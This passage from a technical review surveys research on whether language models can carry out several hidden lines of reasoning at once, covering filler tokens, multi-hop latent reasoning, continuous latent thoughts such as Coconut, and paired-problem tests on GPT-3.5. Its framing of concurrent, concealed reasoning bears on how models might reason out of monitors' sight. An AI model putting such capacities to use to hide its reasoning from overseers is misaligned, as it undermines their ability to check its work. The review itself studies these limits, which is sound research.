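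The limit has not grown much either. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that their version of the measure mostly follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If newer models can reason through more steps than GPT-4 could without writing them out, most of the improvement probably comes from better use of the layers.

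### What extra positions add

Extra token positions can also give a model more room for parallel work. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, worked out what this can achieve for transformers with a fixed number of layers that receive blank tokens after the input. The number of blanks can grow as any fixed power of the input length, so an input of *n* tokens might come with *n*² or *n*³ blanks.

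They proved that these transformers can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of levels can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of that length. The circuits can use AND gates, OR gates and gates that take a majority vote. The proof gives each blank its own case to check. For instance, to check whether any three numbers in a list add to zero, a network could use one blank for each choice of three numbers and check all the choices at the same time.

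A transformer stays within TC⁰ however many blanks it is given. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, this rules out a general solution to problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. Those problems require more steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can get these steps by looping, or running the same block of layers repeatedly. The faster the number of runs grows with input length, the larger the class of problems the network can solve. A written chain of thought also adds steps in sequence. So does feeding a hidden vector back as the next input, and this method can let a model search many branches of a graph together.

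Merrill and Sabharwal analysed an idealised form of attention that averages only the best matches. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) extended the result to the softmax attention that real models use. They found that width makes no difference to what the network can compute once there are enough bits to distinguish each position from the others. Depth and numerical precision still matter. If the number of bits per value stays fixed as inputs grow, the network can no longer compute majority votes and is limited to a weaker class of computations.

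The theorems describe how resources must grow with the input, so they place no limit on any particular short problem. They do suggest that spreading a silent task over a page of unrelated text could give the model plenty of room for parallel work, but that adding more text would not help with a silent chain of steps that is too long for the model's layers.

### Training a network to use dots

In 2024 it was unclear whether a network could learn to use such positions. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a task called 3SUM. Given a list of short strings of digits, the network had to decide whether the digits of any three strings summed to a multiple of 10 in every place. With lists of six strings, it could learn to answer immediately. With lists of 12, it reached only 66 percent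 accuracy, close to guessing, but it got every answer right when a row of dots stood between the list and the answer.

Dots suit this task because a network can divide the work among them in advance. It can add the first and second strings at one dot, the first and third at another, and so on for every pair. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether some third string completes the sum. To confirm that the dots were doing useful computation, Pfau and colleagues froze all of the network except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots, reaching 98 percent when the layer could use 60 percent of them.

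In a second task, the network counted pairs that summed to zero, but the digits were scrambled and the code for unscrambling them came at the end of the input. The best run scored 93.6 percent with filler and 78.7 percent without. Here the filler was the input repeated with dots between the items. Pfau and colleagues argue that any easy text, even "Lorem ipsum", could serve as filler as long as the network has spare capacity at those positions.

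The training was much more artificial than the task. Half of the examples had dots, and the other half had a written chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. This taught the network a method it could carry out on all the dots at once. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent, no better than without dots. When they used a more human chain of thought, in which later steps depended on earlier results, the network failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. People's written reasoning mostly has this dependent form, so ordinary text does little to help a model discover parallel methods.

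At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on standard questions. Some later models benefit from it without special training.

### How long a silent chain gets in practice

Researchers measure the length of a single silent chain of reasoning with multi-hop questions, which a model must answer immediately, without writing out any steps. For example, "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" has two hops, because the model needs the atomic number, 37, before it can recall the winner for 1937.

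Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a set of such questions from facts that models already know. The facts in each question are unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have seen them together, and always giving the most common answer scores under 5 percent. These were the best results for three models:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
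| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The figures for Claude and Gemini include filler, a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. The Gemini result is less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to write the start of its answer and mark as wrong any response with visible reasoning. The newest of these models is about a year old, so current ones may do better.

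Greenblatt also compared sequential steps with parallel ones. To add two recalled facts, such as the age at which someone died and an atomic number, a model can recall both at once. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a step that depends on the others. Accuracy fell to 7.3 percent for Claude and 36 percent for Gemini. Models also did better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number of hops, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. One would expect this pattern from the architecture. However, the recalled facts all feed into one sum, so the result concerns parallel steps within a single line of reasoning.

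The number of layers alone doesn't explain why chains are so short. When Greenblatt put the facts for each hop into the prompt as tables, like the lists in the example above, and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every two-hop and three-hop problem and over 75 percent of the four-hop ones. It evidently has enough layers for four steps of simple matching. Chains fail at fewer hops when the facts are stored in the weights. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the intermediate fact correctly but then fail to use it in higher layers, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports the same of LLaMA-2. A plausible reason is that a model stores many of its facts in particular layers. If the intermediate result arrives after those layers, the model can't retrieve the second fact, even with layers left.

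Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had been taught, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Allen-Zhu (2025) shows in *Physics of Language Models* how slowly two-hop reasoning can develop. He trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens of text each. The test needed no stored knowledge. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then named three more, each described only as born in the same year as a named person from the first group. The question was when one of these three was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 percent. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 percent, and most of that advantage vanished when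 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the other models stayed within five points of guessing, although they were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year directly.

The larger transformers had 32 layers, about ten times what two lookups should need, so their architecture allowed the two-hop answer. But they had barely learned to produce it after training on a trillion tokens of good general text. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may well learn the skill. The success of Claude Opus 4.5 on three-hop tables suggests the same.

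### Networks built for several streams

Engineers have built networks that process several inputs together, usually to save time or computing power. *DataMUX* (Murahari and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called data multiplexing, which applies a different fixed transformation, such as a rotation, to each input and then averages the results into vectors no larger than those for a single input. A transformer processes the mixture once, and an added module at the end separates it into one output per input. Training began with a warm-up in which the network learned to recover each input's words from the mixture.

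In one test, the network had to judge whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Mixing 20 pairs at a time lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and mixing 40 lowered it by less than 4. MUX-PLMs, a 2023 successor, included the mixing in large-scale pre-training. It used fewer inputs in each mixture, and performance fell by 1 to 4 percent across a range of language tasks.

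Data multiplexing is the closest of these systems to the two chains of lookups, because unrelated inputs share the same vectors in the same forward pass and still produce separate answers. It also qualifies the finding of Feng, Musslick, Cohen and colleagues that tasks interfere when they share a representation. DataMUX runs up to 40 copies of the same task through the same weights with little loss, so training can keep even very similar computations separate if it rewards that separation. But DataMUX uses fixed transformations to give each input its own directions from the start, while a general-purpose model would have to arrange this itself. The tasks also require only a label, not a chain of several steps.

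The model in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its streams as separate text. It works through a table in which each column is a stream, such as the user's words, the model's thinking or its reply. Each forward pass fills in one row, producing a token or a blank for every output column. Each stream can use the earlier rows of every stream, so the model can start solving a problem while the user is still typing it.

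To measure how using several streams affects accuracy, Su and colleagues trained the same models in the ordinary single-stream format. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 89.4 percent with one stream and 88.9 percent with several on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With several streams, its accuracy rose from 60.8 to 64 percent on harder mathematics problems and fell from 75.1 to 74.7 percent on a reading test. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ten streams, eight of them for internal thinking.

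It is less surprising that performance barely drops when you consider that each stream has its own token positions, and therefore its own residual stream, so two streams never have to share a vector. Each stream also writes out its steps, so the limit on serial depth doesn't apply. In every test, the streams played different roles in one shared task and read each other's text. They were concurrent and persistent, but not independent or concealed. A simple extension would be to give two streams unrelated problems.

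Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, connect two networks through their internal states. A primary model writes the answer, while an auxiliary model runs alongside it and can use a tool such as a calculator. At each token, a small trained interface passes information in both directions. In the direction from primary to auxiliary, it updates the auxiliary's hidden state *h*ₐ using the primary's state *h*ₚ:

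*h*ₐ ← (1 − σ) *h*ₐ + σ *f*(*h*ₚ)

Here *f* translates between the two models' internal representations, and σ is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the signal gets in. The other direction works the same way. The weights of both models stay fixed, and the primary never receives the calculator's output as text.

With two copies of a half-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on arithmetic from 37.7 to 95.7 percent. The improvement came from the calculator, since a pair retrained without one reached only 46.2 percent. In a separate run, the interface alone, with no second model, reached 48.2 percent, so the second network contributed little reasoning. On GSM8K, where arithmetic was not the main difficulty, accuracy fell from 50 to 36.2 percent. Flamant and colleagues suggest that the incoming signals disrupt reasoning that the primary model already does well. The formula offers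 one reason, because letting in more of the other model's signal means keeping less of the receiver's own state. Two computations that used separate directions would not have to displace each other.

The Bicameral Model shows that a second, auxiliary stream can be useful while staying entirely out of the main text, and that it can also damage the main task. In one test, the auxiliary stream wrote programs suited to a mathematics problem without seeing the problem's text. But the model has two full sets of layers and does two forward passes per token, so it can't show that one network can carry both streams.

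All of these systems depended on specially designed training. Besides the written pair sums for the dots and the warm-up for DataMUX, Su and colleagues had other models write conversations in table form, and Flamant and colleagues placed each tool call at a point where the primary had already produced the information it needed. Ordinary text contains nothing like these examples. The systems prove that transformers can keep separate computations apart, sometimes with very little loss of performance, but they can't show that a general-purpose model has learned to do so. Allen-Zhu likewise considers whether a model can learn a solution far more important than whether one exists.

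## Continuous latent thoughts that hold several search branches

In a written chain of thought, a model commits to one token at a time, because only the chosen token re-enters the network. Some researchers skip this choice and feed back a vector, called a continuous latent thought. This vector could in principle carry several possible next steps, so a model might explore several branches of a problem in the same forward pass.

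### Feeding the hidden state back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A marker in the text switches the model into latent mode. In this mode, the final vector at each position becomes the input at the next, until a second marker switches the model back to text. Each latent thought therefore adds to the serial depth, as a written token would.

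An ordinary model has never received such inputs, so Hao and colleagues first trained it on written reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with continuous thoughts in stages. Suppose a problem's written solution has four steps. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, a continuous thought replaces the first step and the model writes the other three. Then two thoughts replace the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left as text. Training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text, so a thought has to help with that prediction but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

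The main test was ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that Alex is a lempus and every lempus is a zhorpus, along with many similar links, and then ask which of two categories Alex belongs to. Many of the links lead to dead ends. GPT-2 trained as Coconut answered 97 percent correctly, compared with 77.5 percent for GPT-2 trained to write out its steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reproduced the result, with 96.3 and 77.7 percent. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and trained directly on latent thoughts, accuracy was only 76.1 percent, about the same as when the model was trained to answer immediately. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Coconut scored 34.1 percent, compared with 16.5 percent for answering immediately and 42.9 percent for writing out the steps.

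Hao and colleagues examined what the thoughts contained by switching the model back to text early and measuring how likely it was to name each category next. In one puzzle, Alex had links to four categories. After one thought, "lempus" was the most likely at 0.33, with the rest of the probability spread over other options. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus" and not from "lempus". Committing to "lempus" after the first thought would have put the model on the wrong branch. Hao and colleagues compared this to breadth-first search, which follows every link one step from the start, then every link from the points it reached, and so on.

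### A thought as a sum of nodes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a transformer could hold several search branches in a continuous latent thought. Superposition here means storing several items in one vector as a weighted sum of their separate directions. The paper's task is graph reachability. The prompt lists the edges of a graph, each a one-way link from one node to another, then names two candidate nodes and a starting node, the root. The model has to pick the one candidate that can be reached from the root.

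Take a graph with seven nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→G. The root is A, and the candidates are E and G. Each node has a vector of length 1, written in lower case, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. In the construction, the thought after *c* steps is the sum of the vectors of all nodes within *c* steps of the root, scaled back to length 1:

| Thought | Nodes within reach | Vector |
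|---|---|---|
| *t*₀ | A | *a* |
| *t*₁ | A, B, C | (*a* + *b* + *c*) / √3 |
| *t*₂ | A, B, C, D, E | (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e*) / √5 |

A two-layer transformer can compute each row from the one before. A marker follows each edge in the prompt, and attention heads in the first layer copy the edge's source and target into separate parts of the vector at that marker. The vector at the marker after "C E" therefore holds both C and E. In the second layer, a single head compares the current thought with the source of every edge. The thought *t*₁ overlaps with *a*, *b* and *c*, so the head attends to the five edges that start at A, B or C and adds their targets to the thought. It does not attend to F→G, because *t*₁ contains no *f*. The rest of the layer removes any tiny weights and makes the remaining ones equal, which gives *t*₂.

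The model then compares its last thought, *t*₂, with both candidates. The overlap with *e* is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the overlap with *g* is zero, so the model answers E without ever having to choose between B and C.

The number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, *D*, which is the greatest number of edges separating any two connected nodes. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that write their steps as text, the best known method needs on the order of *n*² steps for *n* nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of five would therefore take about five thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 written tokens. Zhu and colleagues didn't prove that no shorter general method exists for written reasoning. Their construction also needs a very wide model, because every token in the vocabulary gets its own perpendicular direction.

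They then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles of three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them. The same network with written steps solved about 75 percent, and a 12-layer one solved 83 percent. Each thought overlapped much more with nodes within reach than with other nodes. The overlap was greater still for frontier nodes, which the search has only just reached, and greatest for nodes on the correct path. The second layer's attention to different kinds of edge followed the same order:

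| Kind of edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at a node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Starts at a reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Starts at a frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Lies on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The trained network therefore comes close to the construction, but it weights the branches less evenly. By the fourth step, edges on the correct path get nearly four times the frontier average, so the other branches are still present but count for much less.

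### Why training produces a mixture

In training, the network saw only one correct path for each puzzle, so it isn't obvious why it would learn to keep other branches. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analysed this for a simplified version of the second layer, assuming that the first had already learned to copy the edges. Their explanation turns on one number, the index-matching logit *μ*, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that start at nodes it contains. If node *v* has weight *λ*ᵥ in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

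*β*ᵥ = *λ*ᵥ + *μ* × (the sum of *λ*ᵤ over all edges *u*→*v*)

where *λ* is zero for nodes the thought doesn't contain. In the small graph, *t*₁ gives A, B and C a weight of 1/√3 each. Leaving out this common factor, the next weights are 1 for A, 1 + *μ* for B and C, 2*μ* for D and *μ* for E. D gets twice as much as E only because two edges lead to it.

If *μ* is zero, the search never gets past B and C. If *μ* is very large, the model strongly favours whichever node has the most incoming edges. The analysis exponentiates these weights to get probabilities, so at *μ* = 10 the model would give D about 320 times the probability of E. That would be a serious mistake if the correct path goes through E.

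Training raises or lowers *μ* in proportion to

*d*\* − *F*(*μ*)

Here *d*\* is the number of edges that lead from reached nodes to the correct next node. *F*(*μ*) is the same count averaged over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each one. If E is the correct next node in the small graph, *d*\* is 1, and *μ* stops changing at about 1.15. At that point D is 1.9 times as likely as E, and E is 1.9 times as likely as the unreachable G. The model has learned to prefer nodes it can reach (exploitation) without putting all the probability on one of them (exploration). A thought with comparable weights on several nodes is a superposition.

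This balance fails, and *μ* grows without limit, if the correct node always has the most incoming edges or if training rewards the model equally for naming any reachable node. In experiments with the full two-layer network, the difference in attention logits between frontier edges and others levelled off at around 60 when training used the single correct path, but kept climbing when training used a version of the reward for any reachable node. Yet in *Reasoning by Superposition*, a model trained to name a random frontier node also solved nearly every puzzle and produced similar latent thoughts. A bounded *μ* therefore explains how training on one demonstrated path can lead to a superposition, but there may be other ways to get one.

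### Whether the model needs its thoughts

Hao and colleagues' own results gave a reason for doubt, because most of Coconut's advantage over written steps on ProsQA came from the staged training. GPT-2 trained with the same stages scored 96.6 percent with fixed pause tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, and 95.5 percent with nothing in their place. The thoughts did matter on GSM8K, where these two versions scored 24.1 and 21.6 percent and Coconut scored 34.1.

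Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the test that had suggested breadth-first search and added these controls. The version with pause tokens showed the same pattern, although it never feeds a hidden state back in. Removing all the thoughts from a trained Coconut model lowered its accuracy only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on ProsQA, but from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on GSM8K. In arithmetic, however, the thoughts rarely held two intermediate results together. The signs of parallel search in these GPT-2 models therefore came mostly from the graph task, where the model barely needed the thoughts. Aswal and colleagues still think the thoughts have some effect on that task, because greatly amplifying certain directions in them could change the answer.

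Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same when they started from pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the final answer dominated the model's internal state from the start. The model apparently solved the puzzle while reading it and then carried the answer through the thoughts. By contrast, in small networks trained from scratch, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node and substantial weight to its wrong neighbours. Removing them cut a two-layer network's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Guessing between two candidates would score 50 percent, so removing the thoughts probably stopped the network from naming either candidate. The network therefore relied on its thoughts, but they did less of the search than the size of the drop suggests.

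The two groups of models differed in their training stages as well as in pretraining, so comparing them doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary text prevents superposition. The networks trained from scratch learned to name only the next node after each thought, while the pretrained ones learned to write out the whole remaining path. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) changed Coconut's training so that early stages rewarded only the next step and later stages reused examples from earlier ones. Accuracy on ProsQA was then 93.6 percent, and it fell to about 4 percent when noise disrupted the thoughts. Much of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how the stages reward the model.

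Width matters too. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models with about 15 million parameters each. A model with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96 percent, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4 percent. The hand-built solution may explain the difference, since it needs few layers but a separate direction for every node.

The best evidence that a model uses the alternatives comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*. They took one of the networks trained from scratch on graph puzzles and, at one step in mid-search, converted the latent thought into its single most likely token, inserted that token and let the latent reasoning continue. Progress towards the right answer slowed markedly. A random disturbance of about the same size had little effect, so the slowdown came from losing what the rest of the vector contained.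 However, the network had never processed a written token in the middle of its latent thoughts, and this may have disrupted its reasoning in a way the random disturbance did not.

Chen and colleagues also found that more thoughts don't always help. Once the right answer led the other candidates, later thoughts sometimes put a wrong one ahead, so branches that share a vector evidently keep competing. In a GPT-2 Coconut model, stopping early when little further progress seemed likely raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 71.7 to 78.9 percent.

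### Mixed tokens in larger models

Soft thinking gives a large model a mixture of tokens as input without retraining it. The program averages the embeddings of the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds in the average instead of a single token. If "let" has probability 0.6 and "I" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "let" plus 0.4 times that of "I". Its inventors hoped the model would follow both continuations at once.

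*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Soft thinking averaged 72.1, 80.1 and 79.2 percent over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Ordinary random sampling of tokens did better with every model, averaging 78.5, 82.4 and 83.0 percent.

To see why, they examined nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B. At each step they ran the model on the mixture, on its most likely token alone, and on its second most likely token alone. The predictions from the mixture were almost identical to those from the top token and usually had almost nothing in common with those from the second. They then picked steps where the two tokens had different meanings, weighted them 0.6 and 0.4, and decoded the internal state at each layer. Both continuations became more likely over the first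 two or three layers. After that, the top token's continuation dominated and the other became less likely.

The million-step result is weaker than it looks, because one token usually made up nearly all of the mixture. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured how spread out the weights were in QwQ-32B's mixtures and found an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about what a 96 to 4 split between two tokens would give. If a model ignores 4 percent of its input, that is weak evidence that it can't think in parallel. The test at 0.6 and 0.4 avoids this problem, as does another test by the same group, which fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, a small open model. Pythia's predictions still narrowed sharply in the last layers, and the narrowing grew stronger over the course of pretraining. A copy with random weights showed no such effect. So training to predict one next token seems to push a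 model towards choosing one reading of a mixed input.

Wu and colleagues partly remedied this by adding random noise to the mixing weights at each step, after which soft thinking outperformed both its plain version and written reasoning. But noise sometimes gives a different token the largest weight, so the improvement could come from following a more varied single path. Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, trained models on mixtures. At each step the model samples several tokens and averages their embeddings, and reinforcement learning rewards chains of these mixtures that end in a correct answer. The trained models outperformed written reasoning on difficult mathematics problems and used shorter chains. Mixtures can therefore be useful to a model trained on them, but accuracy alone can't establish that the separate continuations survive beyond the next step or two.

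Whether alternatives appear to survive may also depend on where in the model they are measured. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained latent reasoners based on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They used both Coconut and CODI, a method that trains a model's hidden states to match those of a version that writes out its steps. They chose yes-or-no questions to which a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, and measured its support for each answer after every thought. The probabilities the model would give if it answered at that point strongly favored one answer from early on. A readout taken from the thought vector itself showed considerable support for both answers until the last step. The rejected answer may therefore remain in the vector after the output probabilities have settled on the other. But as the controls by Aswal and colleagues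 demonstrate, the model does not necessarily use the information that a readout can recover.

These results are mostly compatible. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only to predict tokens mostly discards the weaker part of a mixture within one forward pass. Small networks trained from scratch on graph puzzles keep several branches over several passes and seem to rely on them. For pretrained models that learn continuous thoughts later, whether they keep several branches depends on the training and the task, and there is still little evidence that the branches affect the model's answer.

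### From branches to independent lines

Suppose a network really does search a graph in this way. It then advances several branches in one forward pass, keeps them from one pass to the next and writes nothing about them. That meets the conditions of concurrency, persistence and concealment. The argument that it still doesn't amount to independent lines of reasoning has four premises:

1. All the branches serve one question, and only one of them supplies the answer.
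2. The network advances every branch with the same operation.
3. The sum doesn't record which starting point led to which node.
4. Two unrelated problems need different operations, and their intermediate results have to stay apart because the model must give both answers.

The first premise is true of every system described here, but it doesn't rule out independence while the search is running. Deleting *c* from *t*₁ in the small graph removes E from the next thought but leaves D, because B also leads to it. One branch can change without affecting the other, as the test for independence requires. However, the search gives only one answer. At the end, the model compares the thought with the two candidates and doesn't use anything else it found. The branches also share a fixed total length, so each one's weight falls as the search spreads, from 0.58 per node in *t*₁ to 0.45 in *t*₂ and 0.1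 once there are 100 nodes. This does no harm if the vectors are perfectly perpendicular, but in a real network, where directions overlap, weak branches would be easier to lose.

The second premise explains why the search takes so little compute. A single attention head can advance any number of branches because following an edge is the same operation everywhere in the graph. That head would be useless for multiplying two numbers, but each layer has many heads, and unrelated problems could use different ones. So the premise limits what graph search can show about unrelated problems, but it gives no reason to think a network couldn't solve them together.

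The third premise does more damage. Suppose the model has to answer two questions about the same graph: which of E and G can be reached from A, and which can be reached from F? The obvious approach is to start with both roots in one thought, (*a* + *f*)/√2. After two steps the thought is

(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* + *f* + *g*) / √7

E and G now have the same weight, about 0.38. The search has correctly found that both can be reached from somewhere, but the thought doesn't connect E with A or G with F. The model therefore can't answer either question, even though it took every step both needed.

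The best reply is that the second search could have its own directions and its own attention head, as with the two chains of lookups. The thought would then hold one vector for "E, reached from A" and a perpendicular one for "E, reached from F". Zhu and colleagues note that a network can use rotations to pack several such spaces into one vector, and DataMUX separates its inputs in much the same way. The labels are therefore missing because of this particular construction, not because vectors can't hold them. However, training on puzzles with a single root never rewards a network for learning such labels, and the analysis of *μ* explains only why the network keeps several options when it is unsure which one is right.

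This reply also shows that the fourth premise is too strong. Two searches from different roots use the same operation, but they would be independent if each produced its own answer and neither affected the other. Unrelated problems typically involve different operations, but two lines of reasoning need only separate storage. The argument therefore shows that Coconut's branches shouldn't be treated as independent lines, but it doesn't prove that continuous thoughts couldn't carry such lines.

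In latent mode, the model doesn't have to output a word, so the final vector of each pass can hold the search. When the model writes text, it needs that vector to produce the next word. Even a network that could search from two roots would therefore not be working silently on one thing while it wrote about another.

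## Tests that pose two problems and allow no written working

A simple test can look for two lines of reasoning in an ordinary language model. The tester gives the model problems with several dependent steps, allows only a single number as the answer, and finds the longest chain of steps it can handle. The tester then puts two such problems in one prompt, again allowing only one number as the answer. If the second problem takes no steps away from the first, the model should handle about as long a chain in each as it did in one alone. If both problems share a fixed number of steps, the total across the two should equal the length of the longest single chain.

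### One chain or two in GPT-3.5

Two researchers ran this test on the January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. To get its best performance, they trained it further on examples of each task, which is called fine-tuning.

The first task used a function that shuffles the numbers from 1 to 30. If *f* sends 3 to 5 and 5 to 1, then *f*(*f*(3)) is 1, so applying the function repeatedly is a chain of lookups. After 900 training examples, GPT-3.5 could apply a function up to six times, though its accuracy fell gradually with each added application, and from seven applications on its accuracy was no better than chance.

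In the paired version, GPT-3.5 had to compute a sum such as *f*(*f*(*x*)) + *g*(*g*(*y*)). It did so badly at first that the researchers cut the range from 30 numbers to 6 and mixed easier cases into the training. It then got nearly every *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) right, but it still could not learn *f*(*f*(*x*)) + *g*(*g*(*y*)) after several more attempts at training. The model had some success when it had to apply *g* twice and *f* at most once, but none when the roles were reversed. This happened in several training runs, and the researchers could not explain it.

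In the second task, a story described a pile of rocks that someone alternately added to and multiplied. GPT-3.5 learned to follow one pile through five operations, starting with addition. When the story had two piles and the model had to give their total, it could handle three operations on one pile and one on the other, and it showed faint signs of success with three on one and two on the other. Using formulas instead of stories made little difference.

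The third task used number sequences in which a fixed rule produces each term from earlier ones. In almost every variation, GPT-3.5 failed to learn even to add the third terms of two sequences, though each was only one step from the terms in the prompt. The researchers found this task hard for the model in general, so the failure is weak evidence about the effect of pairing problems.

### How much the extra sum explains

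The paired problems contain a step that the single ones lack, because the model has to add its two results. If that addition costs as much as any other step, each chain in a pair should come out one step shorter than a chain on its own:

| Task | Longest single chain | Expected for a pair if the second problem is free | Reached for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying functions | 6 | 5 + 5 | 1 + 1, and some success at 1 + 2 |
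| Adding and multiplying | 5 | 4 + 4 | 3 + 1, and perhaps a little at 3 + 2 |

The model lost far more than one step. For the piles of rocks, a fixed limit on the total number of operations fits the results well. The 3 + 1 case amounts to ((*a* + *b*) × *c* + *d*) + (*e* + *f*), which has five operations, as many as the longest single chain. The 3 + 2 case has six, but its numbers stay smaller than those in a single chain of five, so the researchers did not consider it much of a gain.

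The model did worse on the paired functions than it should have if its only limit were a fixed number of steps. Applying each function twice and adding the results takes five steps, fewer than the six that GPT-3.5 managed with one function, and the paired version used only six numbers instead of 30. Something besides the number of steps must have made the task harder. Perhaps the model confused the two functions, since both were lists of the same few numbers. The addition may also be harder than a lookup. And because the model gave only the total, an answer with one chain right and the other wrong looks like a complete failure.

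GPT-3.5 had room for parallel work. When the researchers asked it for plain sums of many numbers, it learned to add at least 50 of them without reaching an obvious limit. Additions like these can be done at the same time. But the model struggled when it had to keep two chains going, each with its own intermediate results.

### Similar problems and light training

Each test paired two problems of the same kind. The researchers suggested that a model might handle two very different tasks better, because they might use different parts of the residual stream. This is consistent with the account of shared representations by Feng, Musslick, Cohen and colleagues. Two problems of the same kind may both need the same attention head in the same layer, such as one that has learned to look up a number in a list. The experiment therefore tested one of the least favourable combinations.

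A critic found the failure surprising because data multiplexing lets a network process dozens of mixed inputs together, and suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was to blame. OpenAI did not disclose how the service worked, but the critic guessed that it trained a small add-on and left the model's own weights unchanged, which is cheap but tends to be poor at teaching new skills. The pricing supported this guess, since customers were not charged for storing a separate copy of the model. As a check, the critic proposed filling the prompt with solved examples instead of fine-tuning.

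The researchers had already tried this with 50 examples. GPT-3.5 then got about 60 percent right when it applied one function twice to a range of six numbers, where informed guessing would get at most 25 percent. It failed at *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), which the fine-tuned model solved almost perfectly, so the service did teach the model something, although full training might have taught it more. The researchers replied that data multiplexing involves much heavier training, whereas they wanted to bring out abilities GPT-3.5 already had. They tried to settle the matter with open models but lacked the hardware, and could barely fine-tune one with 1.4 billion parameters.

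The reply about training seems right, and it narrows the conclusion. The experiment is decent evidence that GPT-3.5, as released, could not run two similar chains. It is weak evidence about transformers in general, and weaker still about current models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is Greenblatt's, which used sums of two recalled facts, and Claude Opus 4.5 got most of them right. But those sums correspond to *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), the one paired case that GPT-3.5 could also solve. The informative case is the next harder one, with two dependent steps on each side.

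### Several answers to one question

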